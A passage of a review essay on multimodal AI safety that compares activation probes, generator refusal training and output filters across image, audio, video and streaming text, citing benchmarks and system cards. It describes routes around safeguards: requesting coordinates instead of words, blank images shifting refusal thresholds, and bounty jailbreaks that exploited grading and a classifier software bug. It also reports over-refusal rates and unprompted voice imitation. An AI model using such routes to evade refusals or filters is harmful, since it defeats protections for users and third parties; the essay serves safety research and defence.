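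In a further experiment, the researchers removed whole directions from the activations and concluded that about 5 directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50. The results for Qwen2.5-VL are less clear-cut. Removing 5 text directions lowered refusals by 5 points and removing 100 lowered them by only 7, so the text effect leveled off early but was small throughout. Removing 5 visual directions lowered refusals by 33 points and removing 50 lowered them by 53, but removing 50 random directions also lowered them by 25. After subtracting the random effect, the first visual direction accounts for 25 points and all 50 for 28. In the four models where the researchers could measure it, the visual effect grew by 9 to 35 points between 5 and 50 directions, before subtracting any random effect. The contrast between text and images is probably real, but these results are weak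 evidence for the number 50.

A probe could still work if the signal were spread widely across neurons, because it adds up contributions from every entry of h and so can use evidence that no single neuron carries. A widely spread signal would be a greater problem for methods that try to repair refusals by adjusting a few neurons.

### The same gap in audio

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the layers of six audio-language models as they answered harmful recordings. At each layer, the researchers used a linear probe to separate harmful recordings that had received an unsafe reply from harmless ones. They also converted each layer's vector into probabilities for the next word and added up those for words that typically open a refusal. In the middle and later layers, the probe separated the recordings increasingly well, while the probability of a refusal stayed near zero.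 They call this the risk-to-refusal gap.

Their defence, AEGIS, reads the signal and then acts on the generator. A small network f at a middle layer produces a risk score g = σ(f(h)), where σ is the logistic function. If g passes a threshold, the system adjusts the vectors in a set of later layers:

h ← h + α·g·B(A(h))

A and B are small matrices trained to produce refusals. The system raises the strength α until the model's tendency to refuse is high enough. The original weights stay fixed.

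AEGIS lowered the average share of unsafe replies from 17.9 to 0.4 per cent across the six models and three benchmarks. When the researchers left the tested benchmark out of the training data, the average was 2.6 per cent, though Voxtral Small still gave unsafe replies to 10 and 13 per cent of the recordings in two of the benchmarks. The refusal rate for harmless spoken questions rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The researchers call this increase marginal, but in Gemma 4 E4B the rate nearly doubled, from 10.8 to 21.2 per cent.

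The best evidence for reading the signal comes from a version of AEGIS that had no risk score and applied the adjustment to every request. In Qwen2-Audio, this version was about as safe as the full AEGIS, but it raised over-refusal by 22 points rather than 5. The probe's contribution was to identify requests that needed no adjustment. Liao and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

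### Does the probe detect harm or style?

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, and harm may not be the only difference. The attack recordings used for AEGIS include distorted audio and conversations between several speakers, while much of the harmless training material was ordinary synthetic speech. A probe could score well on this data by detecting unusual sound.

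Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* how serious this can be for text. Their probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out examples from their training datasets, but far less accurate on new datasets. The accuracy of one probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5 per cent to 29 per cent when it was tested on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On the familiar datasets, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes.

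The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless and kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama probe still flagged 79 per cent of the altered requests from one collection as harmful. When the researchers rephrased those altered requests, it correctly classified 96 per cent of them as harmless. The probe had evidently learned the wording of harmful requests in its training data more than their content.

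Images provide further shortcuts. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues examined five public benchmarks for requests whose safety is supposed to depend on the situation, and found that images alone predicted the labels in all of them. On VLGuard, simple colour statistics reached an AUROC of 0.99 without a vision-language model. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested their projection method on VLGuard, among other datasets, so its success there is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears.

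Controlling for the image alone still left the wording of the requests as a clue. The researchers paired a harmful and a harmless request with the same photograph, so the photograph could not reveal which request was harmful. A probe then reached an AUROC of 0.94. When they replaced every photograph with a grey rectangle, another probe reached 0.96 from the wording alone.

Their strictest test removes both shortcuts by pairing a safe scene and a dangerous scene each with a request to act and a request to describe. Only acting in the dangerous scene is harmful, so a rule that uses only the image or only the text can rank the harmful case first in at most half the groups. The middle-layer probes ranked it first in 96 per cent of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93 per cent for SmolVLM2. This is good evidence for the first premise, at least in two small models and with describing requests drawn from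 only eight templates. It does not show that the models combine the scene and the request in any deep way, because adding a score for danger in the scene to a score for action in the request is enough to rank the harmful case first. Probes that received separately encoded images and requests reached 93 and 86 per cent.

A probe that passes that test may still be unreliable on new material. When probes at the image positions, used for ordinary screening, were trained on one benchmark and tested on another, their AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. Even with the best possible threshold, recall was at most 15 per cent at a false positive rate of about 5 per cent, because the scores no longer reliably ranked harmful cases above harmless ones.

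Defenders of probes can point to cases where the signal did transfer. In a separate check, *V-DEAL* learned refusal directions from text and still images and applied them unchanged to responses about videos. The directions separated refusals from other responses with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96. The best 5 per cent of random directions scored at least 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model, so some random directions can achieve part of that separation. Because the check concerns the inclination to refuse, it does not establish that a harmfulness probe trained on pictures will work on videos.

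In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improve probes for text by appending a short instruction to classify the input. They read the probe at the end of that instruction, then discard the instruction so that it does not affect the reply. On collections entirely absent from the training data, this raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points on a scale of 100. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. Their result does not refute the complaint about style, but it makes the complaint less damaging in practice.

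*VLM-Guard* (2025) offers a competing explanation of why vision-language models fail. It argues that images and text occupy separate regions of a model's internal space, and that adding an image blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. If so, a probe would be less able to separate the two. The four-way test suggests that this blurring does not generally occur in the middle layers of newer models, but it may explain some of the failures in older ones.

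### Does the model have to use the signal?

A probe may recover information that does not affect the model's behaviour. This possibility weakens the claim that a model "knew" a request was harmful and answered anyway, but it matters less for a safety check, which only has to classify the request correctly.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, make this reply with an experiment. They studied two mixture-of-experts models, in which a router at each layer scores many specialised blocks and sends each token to a few of them. They trained a logistic probe on the router scores at the last token of the prompt, joined across all layers. They also tried to make the models safer by changing the scores to favour blocks associated with refusals.

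In Qwen3-VL-30B, the average error over five combinations of safe and unsafe images and text was 33.6 per cent without a defence. Changing the scores lowered it to 32.1 per cent at best, while reading them lowered it to 4.4 per cent. For requests in which the image and text were harmless separately but harmful together, the attack success rate fell from 50.5 to 2 per cent. The blocks chosen for steering overlapped little with those where the probe had its largest weights, so the information useful for detection was mostly not where the researchers had tried to intervene. However, AEGIS shows that intervention can work when a developer trains it.

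The probe also transferred well to harmful requests outside its training data, with an attack success rate of zero on two further benchmarks. A probe that flagged everything unfamiliar would get the same result, so the results on ordinary questions are just as important. On a set of university-level exam questions, the accuracy of the other model, Kimi-VL, fell from 43 to 37 per cent. Requests that the probe passes go through unchanged, so it presumably blocked at least 6 per cent of these questions. If it was as likely to block questions the model could answer as those it couldn't, it blocked about 14 per cent. Kimi-VL's rate of false refusals on safe requests from the benchmark that supplied the probe's training data rose from 3 to 12 per cent. Both effects were much smaller for Qwen3-VL.

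### Access to activations

A probe reads a model's internal vectors, which commercial services do not normally give their customers. A company that uses a closed model through an interface can screen only what it sends and receives, a limit that Liao and colleagues acknowledge for AEGIS. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, because another model's vectors have different meanings and often a different length. AEGIS needed a separate choice of layer for each of its six models. An operator that changes generators can keep its input classifier but has to retrain and retest its probe.

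The developer of a closed model does have access to its internal representations, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. Google and Anthropic already run probes in production. Retraining a probe takes little computing, since a few hundred examples were enough for Wang, Ma and colleagues. It is harder to find examples that resemble the traffic the probe will screen. In experiments by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, harmless examples alone were enough to correct the false positive rate on a new benchmark, but restoring recall also required training on harmful examples from that benchmark.

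## The case for letting the generator decide

Supporters of refusal want the generator to make the safety decision because it writes the reply, while a guard or a probe only produces a score. The generator also has the image, the request and the earlier conversation. A reasoning model can draft an answer, detect that it would get someone hurt, and replace it before the user sees anything, whereas a filter could only withhold the draft.

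The argument is strongest where neither the picture nor the words are harmful on their own. Its main weakness is that the generator's decision can depend on things unrelated to harm, such as whether the user has attached a blank picture.

### How models learn to refuse

A model that has only learned to continue text has no particular tendency to decline anything. Developers add that tendency afterwards, and the simplest way is supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write suitable replies to harmful requests, and the developer adjusts the generator's weights to make those replies more likely. For an image v, a request q and a reply of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

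L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | v, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training a model on example refusals teaches it to imitate them. The model can reduce the loss by learning that certain words in a request tend to precede a refusal, whether or not it has connected those words with the picture.

Preference training uses two replies to the same request, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. In a common version, Direct Preference Optimization, the loss is

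L = −log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. For the question about warming hands at the fire, the worse reply could be "put them right on top" or a flat refusal, so preference pairs can penalise over-refusal as directly as dangerous advice.

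Some developers also train the model to reason about a written policy before it answers. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. A model first writes its reasoning with the policy in its prompt. OpenAI then trains the model to reason the same way without the policy in the prompt, and uses reinforcement learning to favour answers that a judge with access to the policy rates highly. Ren and colleagues borrow the idea for SHIELD, their system for rewriting requests, but they put the relevant rule in the prompt and leave the generator untrained. They note that a shortage of good multimodal safety data, including preference data with images, limits training of every kind.

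### How safe completion differs

Refusal training usually starts from a label on the request: decline if it is harmful, answer if it isn't. Training for safe completion scores the reply instead. In a simple version, a judge gives each reply a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

R = h × s

When the photograph shows a fire, the answer "Put them right on top" has a safety score s near 0. The refusal "I can't help with that" has a helpfulness score h near 0, so both get an overall score near 0. Advice to hold the hands in front of the fire scores well on both measures. This way of scoring matters most when the user's purpose is unclear, because the model only has to judge whether the answer would do harm, not whether the user is malicious.

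The policy Ren and colleagues wrote for SHIELD shows what partial help can look like. On hacking, the model may explain good security practice but not provide exploits. On fraud, it may teach people to recognise scams but not write them. For self-harm, the policy calls for a hard block, but the model should still offer support resources.

Partial help is harder to check than a refusal, though, because almost anyone can recognize a refusal, while judging whether a partial answer is harmless may take knowledge of the subject. A user might also combine several harmless answers into something harmful, which refusing each request would prevent.

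### Harm that appears only in combination

Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, rate the image alone, the text alone and the two together. If S stands for safe and U for unsafe, the simplest compositional harm has the pattern S-S-U. The fire example goes a step further, because even the photograph and the question together are harmless. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the answer:

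| | "Hold them in front, at a distance" | "Put them right on top" |
|---|---|---|
| Open fire | Good advice | Burns |
| Lukewarm radiator | Hands stay cold | Good advice |

To answer well, a system has to recognise the flames, work out that "where" refers to a place in the picture, know that holding hands above a fire burns them, and use all of this in its reply. An input guard could do all but the last of these and would still have no good reason to block the request, which makes this the clearest case for leaving the decision to the generator.

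Other combinations of image and text reveal something about the user. In an example from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), a user shares a picture looking down from a rooftop and asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. A guard that receives both can detect the risk of suicide, and GuardReasoner-Omni flagged most of the examples in the paper's benchmark, SIUO. The generator's advantage is that it can also reply to the user. As the paper points out, "Sorry, I cannot assist with this" is of little use to someone in despair, and a good reply would discourage the act and offer care.

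Images in SIUO had to come from social media or a user's own camera, with no adversarial alterations and no violence, pornography or other explicit harm. The text could not be hateful or violent, or openly encourage anything dangerous. The 167 handwritten examples cover nine areas, ranging from self-harm to privacy. To get more, the researchers gave GPT-4o 2,000 ordinary photographs and asked for questions that seemed safe but could lead to harm. GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions. A check of the text alone removed 55, and human reviewers kept only 102 of the rest.

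The safety filters supplied with GPT-4V and Gemini rated about 95 and 96 per cent of the examples safe, as the researchers intended, so they would have stopped very few. The generators did not do well either. Human judges rated 53 per cent of GPT-4V's replies to the handwritten examples safe, and the median for the other fourteen models was 24 per cent. All fifteen models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

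The more lasting contribution is a second score, which measures whether a reply is effective. On the handwritten examples, an automated judge rated 51 per cent of GPT-4o's replies safe, 96 per cent effective and 47 per cent both. GPT-4V was the safest model, but it often refused without offering useful advice.

Counting only harmful answers can be misleading. When Ren and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 Vision on 100 SIUO examples in 2025, it answered only 6 per cent harmfully, but it refused or offered a safe alternative in just 13 per cent. The other 81 per cent of its replies were irrelevant, meaningless or full of needless disclaimers. Adding SHIELD's instructions to the prompt lowered the share of harmful answers from 87 to 75 per cent in LLaVA-1.5, but raised it from 61 to 72 per cent in Qwen2-VL. External instructions seem to be a poor substitute for a generator that can judge the combination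 of image and text itself.

### Newer benchmarks

VLSU covers many more combinations. It adds a borderline rating for material that discusses a harmful subject in an educational or informative way, such as a question about a historical atrocity. The image, the text and the pair each get one of three ratings, which makes 27 possible patterns, of which 17 occurred in practice. The benchmark has 8,187 examples, each with a different real photograph and labels from three people.

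Palaskar and colleagues mostly asked models to classify the examples. With borderline cases counted as safe, GPT-4o (2024) reached an F1 of 54 out of 100. Among 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71, and GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both 75. GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 also have the same accuracy, so one of the two results may be a copying error. Individual human annotators scored 91 against the majority label. The best models had reached 97 on MM-SafetyBench and almost 100 on *MSTS* (2025), a set of 400 unsafe prompts that combine images and text.

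When the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, five models chose the correct label out of three about 90 per cent of the time. When the image and text were each safe but the pair was unsafe, they were correct only 20 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In 34 per cent of all wrong verdicts on pairs, the model had rated both the image and the text correctly when given each separately. Asking for step-by-step analysis helped the weaker models (GPT-4o's three-label F1 rose from 46 to 54) but made almost no difference to the stronger ones.

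These results are awkward for supporters of refusal because they suggest that generators are bad at the judgement that is supposed to be their strength. But a model can mislabel the fire question and still give sensible advice. The best recent evidence on how models behave, rather than how they classify, comes from Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*. They gave five models 659 VLSU requests, each with a harmless image and a harmful overall purpose, as ordinary questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, refused 94 per cent, but three of the five refused fewer than 60 per cent. Some of these requests sound harmful even without the picture, so refusal rates for purely compositional harm could be lower.

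HoliSafe, the dataset used to train SafeLLaVA, has the five patterns S-S-S, S-S-U, S-U-U, U-S-U and U-U-U. Yang and colleagues use S-S-S to measure over-refusal and the other four to measure the attack success rate. A model that gives a harmful answer to an S-S-U request appears to have failed to combine the image with the text.

But HoliSafe may not measure that ability well. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested fourteen models on 1,400 HoliSafe cases, some S-S-S and some S-S-U. If the harm came from the combination of text and picture, a model given only the text should have had trouble telling them apart. One model reached an AUROC of 0.91 from the text alone, and seven of the fourteen ranked the cases better without the picture than with it. On a test for household robots in which the instruction is identical and only the scene differs, every model stayed close to chance.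 A model could therefore do well on HoliSafe by reading the request carefully and largely ignoring the picture, but that would not help it with the fire and the radiator.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, make a similar complaint about shortcuts based on the text or the image alone. Li and Liu (2026), in *EviSafe*, argue that a final reply cannot show whether a model was safe for the right reason, since a refusal may be only a reaction to a keyword. Their benchmark pairs 1,181 scenarios with 2,452 altered versions in which the decisive evidence has changed, so a model that understands the danger should change its behaviour too. This is a better test than a refusal rate, and existing claims about compositional harm would be more convincing if they had held up under it.

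### A blank image changes the decision

The main objection to relying on refusal is that an irrelevant change can alter the decision on the same request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to requests that never mention a picture. They tested 17 open models on 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. Five of the models can run with or without reasoning before they answer, which made 22 settings.

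A change in the refusal rate could mean that the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it has simply become stricter or looser. To separate the two, the researchers used signal detection theory. If H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two groups better. A lower c means that it refuses more of everything, and c is what the researchers call the refusal threshold. For Qwen3-VL-2B, H rose from 90.1 to 96.8 per cent and F from 40.0 to 74.1 per cent when the blank picture was there. This takes c from about −0.52 to −1.25, a shift of 0.73 towards refusing.

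The threshold shifted clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. The table gives refusal rates in per cent for three of the stricter settings and three of the looser. Positive shifts mean more refusals.

| | Harmless requests, text only | Harmless, blank image | Harmful requests, text only | Harmful, blank image | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 5.8 | 23.0 | 71.0 | 89.2 | +0.76 |
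| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0 | 74.1 | 90.1 | 96.8 | +0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 | 15.6 | 76.9 | 92.5 | +0.69 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 48.2 | 23.8 | −0.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Clean" version | 20.9 | 4.8 | 61.8 | 29.3 | −0.85 |
| MiMo-VL, reasoning on | 22.9 | 3.0 | 90.7 | 71.0 | −0.95 |

The largest rise for harmless requests was 34 percentage points, in Qwen3-VL-2B, and the largest fall for harmful ones was 32.5 points, in the LLaVA model. In all 14 settings where both groups changed clearly, they moved in the same direction.

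Several controls support the conclusion that the presence of an image matters more than what it shows. An ordinary photograph shifted the threshold by about as much as a blank image did (the correlation across settings was 0.97), and a rotating set of twenty photographs did the same in most settings. Researchers also varied the size and number of blank images, and this never reversed the direction of the shift in the 15 tested settings where the original shift was clear. To check whether the longer input caused the shift, they tried neutral text with the same number of tokens as the image. The text did not reproduce the shift in 11 of those 15 settings, but in the other four it had at least about as much effect as the image, so length remains a possible explanation there. A second judge model's verdicts matched the first's on 95 per cent of the answers.

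The researchers also looked inside some of the models. In most settings the image came after the request, so it could not alter the vectors at the request's positions, yet the threshold still moved. When they stopped later positions in MiMo-VL from attending to the image, refusals of harmful requests rose from 68 to 96 per cent, slightly above the text-only rate. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they took the average change caused by the image and added it to the vector at the last input position of text-only requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 44 to 65 per cent, while a random change of the same size had no clear effect. At least in these models, the image seems to act late, on the decision whether to answer.

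Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that their results refute an earlier conclusion, from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, that refusal depends primarily on the text. A blank picture carries no information about whether a request is harmful, so any ability the models had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones still came from the text. The picture moved the threshold at which the models refused. The researchers also counted refusals without grading the answers for harm, so the fall in refusals is an upper limit on the increase in harmful answers. All the models were open, without the filters that a commercial service may add.

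The finding weakens the argument that the generator should decide because it receives every input. The generator combines its inputs, and some of them affect its decision when they shouldn't. A separate classifier that receives only the text gives the same score with or without a picture, and an image filter finds nothing to flag in a blank picture. An operator that measured refusals with text alone would not know how the model behaves when users attach photographs.

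### Asking for a location instead of an answer

Refusal can also depend on the form of the reply. Many vision-language models can mark an object in a picture by returning the coordinates of a point or box, which developers call visual grounding. A program may use the coordinates to click a button or move a robot arm, so a harmful answer can lead directly to an action. In October 2026, Shayegani and colleagues compared requests for an answer in words with requests to mark a location, using 15,401 harmful requests and changing only the form of the reply, not the image or the question.

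The requests came from VLSU, from BBQ-V, a set about social stereotypes, and from Asimov-2.0, which concerns physical danger around robots. In one BBQ-V example, the question is which group of people in a street scene uses drugs. The model replied in words that the image contained no evidence of this, but when the researchers asked for a location, it drew a box.

All five models refused requests for a location less often than the other form of request, on all three sets. The average refusal rates were 19 per cent for locations against 63 per cent for the other form on VLSU, 17 against 76 on BBQ-V, and 13 against 44 on Asimov-2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both forms most often, but its rate on Asimov-2.0 fell from 86 to 40 per cent when the request was for a location. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, refused fewer than 8 per cent of requests for a location in every set.

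The researchers then tried system prompts, including one that told the models to refuse by returning dummy coordinates. Claude's refusal rate for location requests rose to between 66 and 89 per cent, but VisionReasoner-7B's stayed below 5 per cent with every prompt. With the dummy-coordinate prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B still failed to refuse at least 60 per cent of the harmful requests, and its refusal rate for harmless VLSU questions rose from 0 to 44 per cent. The gap between recognition and refusal also appeared on BBQ-V, where 64.5 per cent of VisionReasoner's reasoning traces favoured refusing but the model marked a target more than 99 per cent of the time.

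### Are these only gaps in training?

Defenders of refusal reply that these failures come from how the models were trained. Safety training has mostly trained them to refuse in text, while grounding training has trained them to return coordinates whenever someone asks. If that is right, adding training examples that refuse requests for coordinates should fix the failures.

Shayegani and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two of the models. Each training set contained 120 to 300 refusals, most of them to requests for a location. It also contained 1,400 to 2,200 harmless examples, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything, and about 1,500 ordinary grounding tasks. The table gives refusal rates in per cent for the version that learned to refuse in plain words.

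| | Qwen3-VL-8B before | Qwen3-VL-8B after | VisionReasoner-7B before | VisionReasoner-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU, answer in words | 78.0 | 92.9 | 41.0 | 94.8 |
| VLSU, location | 9.7 | 96.5 | 3.9 | 97.4 |
| BBQ-V, answer in words | 88.8 | 93.0 | 86.1 | 96.6 |
| BBQ-V, location | 15.0 | 92.8 | 0.6 | 95.8 |
| Asimov-2.0, answer in words | 45.7 | 79.9 | 20.1 | 89.0 |
| Asimov-2.0, location | 4.9 | 68.9 | 3.0 | 85.4 |
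| Harmless requests (MOSSBench) | 15.3 | 24.7 | 2.3 | 13.0 |

This is strong but limited support for the reply. A few hundred refusals closed most of the gap, and the models remained as good at ordinary grounding. Refusals also rose on Asimov-2.0, although the training data contained nothing from it. Over-refusal increased on MOSSBench, a separate set of harmless questions, but the increase was mild compared with that in an earlier attempt the researchers cite, in which fine-tuning on VLGuard raised another Qwen3-VL model's over-refusal on the same benchmark from 21 to 95 per cent.

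Changing the training mixture produced the most informative result. When the researchers removed all the safety examples involving locations, Qwen3-VL-8B refused even fewer harmful location requests than before training, 3 per cent at most, so refusal in words did not transfer to locations. With safety examples only for locations, refusals rose for both words and locations, but over-refusal on MOSSBench reached 55 per cent. When the researchers removed the harmless examples designed to prevent over-refusal, the model refused every harmless location request from BBQ-V.

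Training can close a gap of this kind once the developer knows about it and has both harmful and harmless examples in the right form. It may not prevent the next gap, because models now also produce speech, pictures and commands for other software, and each form may need its own examples. OpenAI reports fewer violating images from its thinking mode, but we can't infer from that how the same model would behave when it marks locations. The fine-tuning experiment also covered only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and included no attackers who adapted to the new training.

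The evidence on blank images is weaker. Training influences the effect, since two versions of LLaVA-1.5 released with VLGuard shifted in opposite directions, by −0.85 and +0.48. The instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-8B also shifted in opposite directions. But all four versions shifted, and Zhang and colleagues could not explain why a given model becomes stricter or looser, so a developer would not know in advance which training examples to add.

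Two more recent models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, showed no clear shift in the threshold with a blank picture, so the problem may be shrinking. But with reasoning off, the blank picture lowered Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate for harmless requests from 81 to 71 per cent and barely changed its rate for harmful ones. That is an improvement, but nobody designed it, and an operator would still have to test each new version with and without a picture, on both harmless and harmful requests.

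## The case for checking the finished output

Harm reaches the user through what the system writes, draws or says, so a filter on the output can check that content directly instead of predicting it from the request. Adding a blank picture to a request can change whether a generator refuses it, but doesn't change how dangerous a given answer is.

The wording of the request also matters less. People can ask for the same forbidden instructions in countless ways, but an answer usually has to contain the instructions to be useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic found some support for this. Their output classifiers, which filter text, did better on kinds of attack that were absent from the training data than on familiar ones. They suggest two reasons. Although the requests were new, the answers resembled those in the training data.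 The new attacks also tended to degrade the model's answers, which made the answers look suspicious. The first reason is a real advantage of checking the output, but the second would disappear if attackers found methods that left the answers intact.

A model can also produce harmful output that nobody asked for. During tests of GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, the assistant once shouted "No!" and continued in an imitation of the user's voice. According to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks*, nobody was trying to trick the model, and background noise seems to have been the cause. An input check would therefore have found nothing to block.

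### Pictures

Images are the easiest medium to check once finished, because the system can hold a picture back until the check is complete. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, OpenAI uses its reasoning model to check each finished picture and blocks violations before the user sees them. In the previous version, this check caught 87 per cent of the violating pictures made in standard mode.

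Some categories of content make sense to check only in the finished output. Google Cloud lets customers disallow people in generated images and enforces that setting only on the finished picture. A prompt for a busy market might not mention people, but the picture will almost certainly contain some. Google Cloud's filters for toxic and vulgar language, by contrast, apply only to the prompt.

A picture can also be harmful because of the text in it. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts for infographics and other images that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be potentially helpful. A classifier that looks for nudity or blood would not flag such an infographic, so the company wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images. It reports that the reasoning model applies this policy about as accurately as its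 text systems do, but gives no figures.

OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 suggest that filters matter most where the generator is least safe. The company tested it with prompts designed to produce violating pictures. With the larger model, 77 per cent of the prompts led to a safe picture, OpenAI's checks blocked 22 per cent, and about 1 per cent produced a violating picture that the user would have seen. For sexual content, only 10 per cent led to a safe picture and the checks blocked 89 per cent. For hateful content, the figures were 88 and 12 per cent. But the blocking figures combine checks on the prompt with checks on the picture, so they don't show how much the output check achieved by itself.

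### Speech

Generated speech can be harmful because of its words or its voice. A text filter can check the words in a transcript, but the voice needs a separate check. Checking the voice is easier for generated speech than for uploaded audio. An input check such as SoundGuard has to recognise thousands of possible speakers. The operator of a voice assistant knows the few voices it is supposed to use, so an output check only has to test whether the audio matches one of them.

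OpenAI built a classifier for GPT-4o that, according to DailyAI, detects any voice not on an approved list. This also protects private people, including the user, whose voices a blocklist of public figures would miss. It would not suit a voice-cloning service, which has to produce new voices.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the company's newer voice models, which can listen and speak at the same time. The system checks both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. If it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. It therefore has more options than withholding the output, but the user may already have heard part of the reply.

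The card gives little evidence of how well these live checks work, because its evaluations measure the safety of the models' responses and human testers worked with the system-level protections switched off. The testers found that the models followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation even without those protections, which may make a separate voice check less important than it was for GPT-4o.

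### Video

A video check has to combine several kinds of evidence. For Sora 2, its video generator, OpenAI scanned frames from the finished video, a text description of the scene and an audio transcript. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model then decided whether to block the video. To test the checks, the company ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the generator without safety training and graded the resulting videos. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) as percentages, with the figures for harmless videos converted to false positive rates.

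| | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0 | 3.8 |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4 | 2.4 |
| Self-harm | 99.7 | 5.4 |
| Violence and gore | 95.1 | 3.0 |
| Political persuasion | 95.5 | 1.3 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8 | 0.9 |

These are good figures for a new medium, and they measure the output check directly because the generator had no tendency to refuse. The harmless videos presumably came from the same adversarial prompts, so the false positive rate for ordinary users was probably lower. The system was weakest on sound, which it judged only from a transcript. OpenAI conceded in *Creating with Sora safely* that perfect protections for audio are difficult. The figures are now historical, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video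 app* (2026).

Google's video generator, Veo, also has an output check. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, a customer who receives fewer videos than requested can infer that the check blocked the others. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives*, a user complains that the service withheld the same unremarkable clip three times because of a problem with its audio. Each attempt used part of a small daily quota. One complaint can't establish how often this happens, or even that the filter was wrong, but it illustrates a drawback of checking last. When the filter blocks a harmless video, the user has already waited for it and used a generation.

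### Text that appears as the model writes it

Chat assistants usually display text as they generate it, so an output filter must work before the answer is complete. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, are a well-documented attempt to solve this problem. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting methods that extract detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The system paired an input classifier with an output classifier that could stop an answer partway through.

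Both classifiers learned from artificial examples. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model without safety training to generate requests and answers for each kind. They then varied the examples through translation, paraphrase and known attack methods. They included permitted content to limit over-refusal. Examples about school chemistry, for instance, were meant to keep the classifiers from learning to block everything that mentions a chemical.

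The output classifier gives a score z at every token. The system turns these scores into an estimate that the whole answer will be harmful:

p_t = max over τ ≤ t of σ(z_τ)

where σ is the logistic function. Taking the highest value so far reflects how streaming works, since the system cannot undo a decision to stop. Training compares p_t with the label of the complete answer at every position. The researchers began with the plain score σ(z_t) and moved gradually to the maximum, because training on the maximum from the start could be unstable. When p_t passes a threshold, the answer stops.

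Streaming therefore brings back some of the prediction that checking the output was supposed to avoid. A filter can act too late and let harmful text through, or act too early and stop an answer that would have turned out harmless. To measure how often harmful text gets through, Sharma and colleagues cut off each answer where the output classifier would have stopped it, and used a language model to judge the text up to that point. Harmful information had already appeared in 117 of about 10,000 attempts, or 1.2 per cent. The system failed to block a further 3.3 per cent of attempts.

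### Testing the classifiers

Anthropic tested a prototype through a public bounty programme. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the system to answer those questions. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a submission after learning which answers had succeeded. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

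None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, but no report answered more than five in full detail. The most successful methods mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was almost harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to match many items on the marking scheme. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error in the software around the classifier, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

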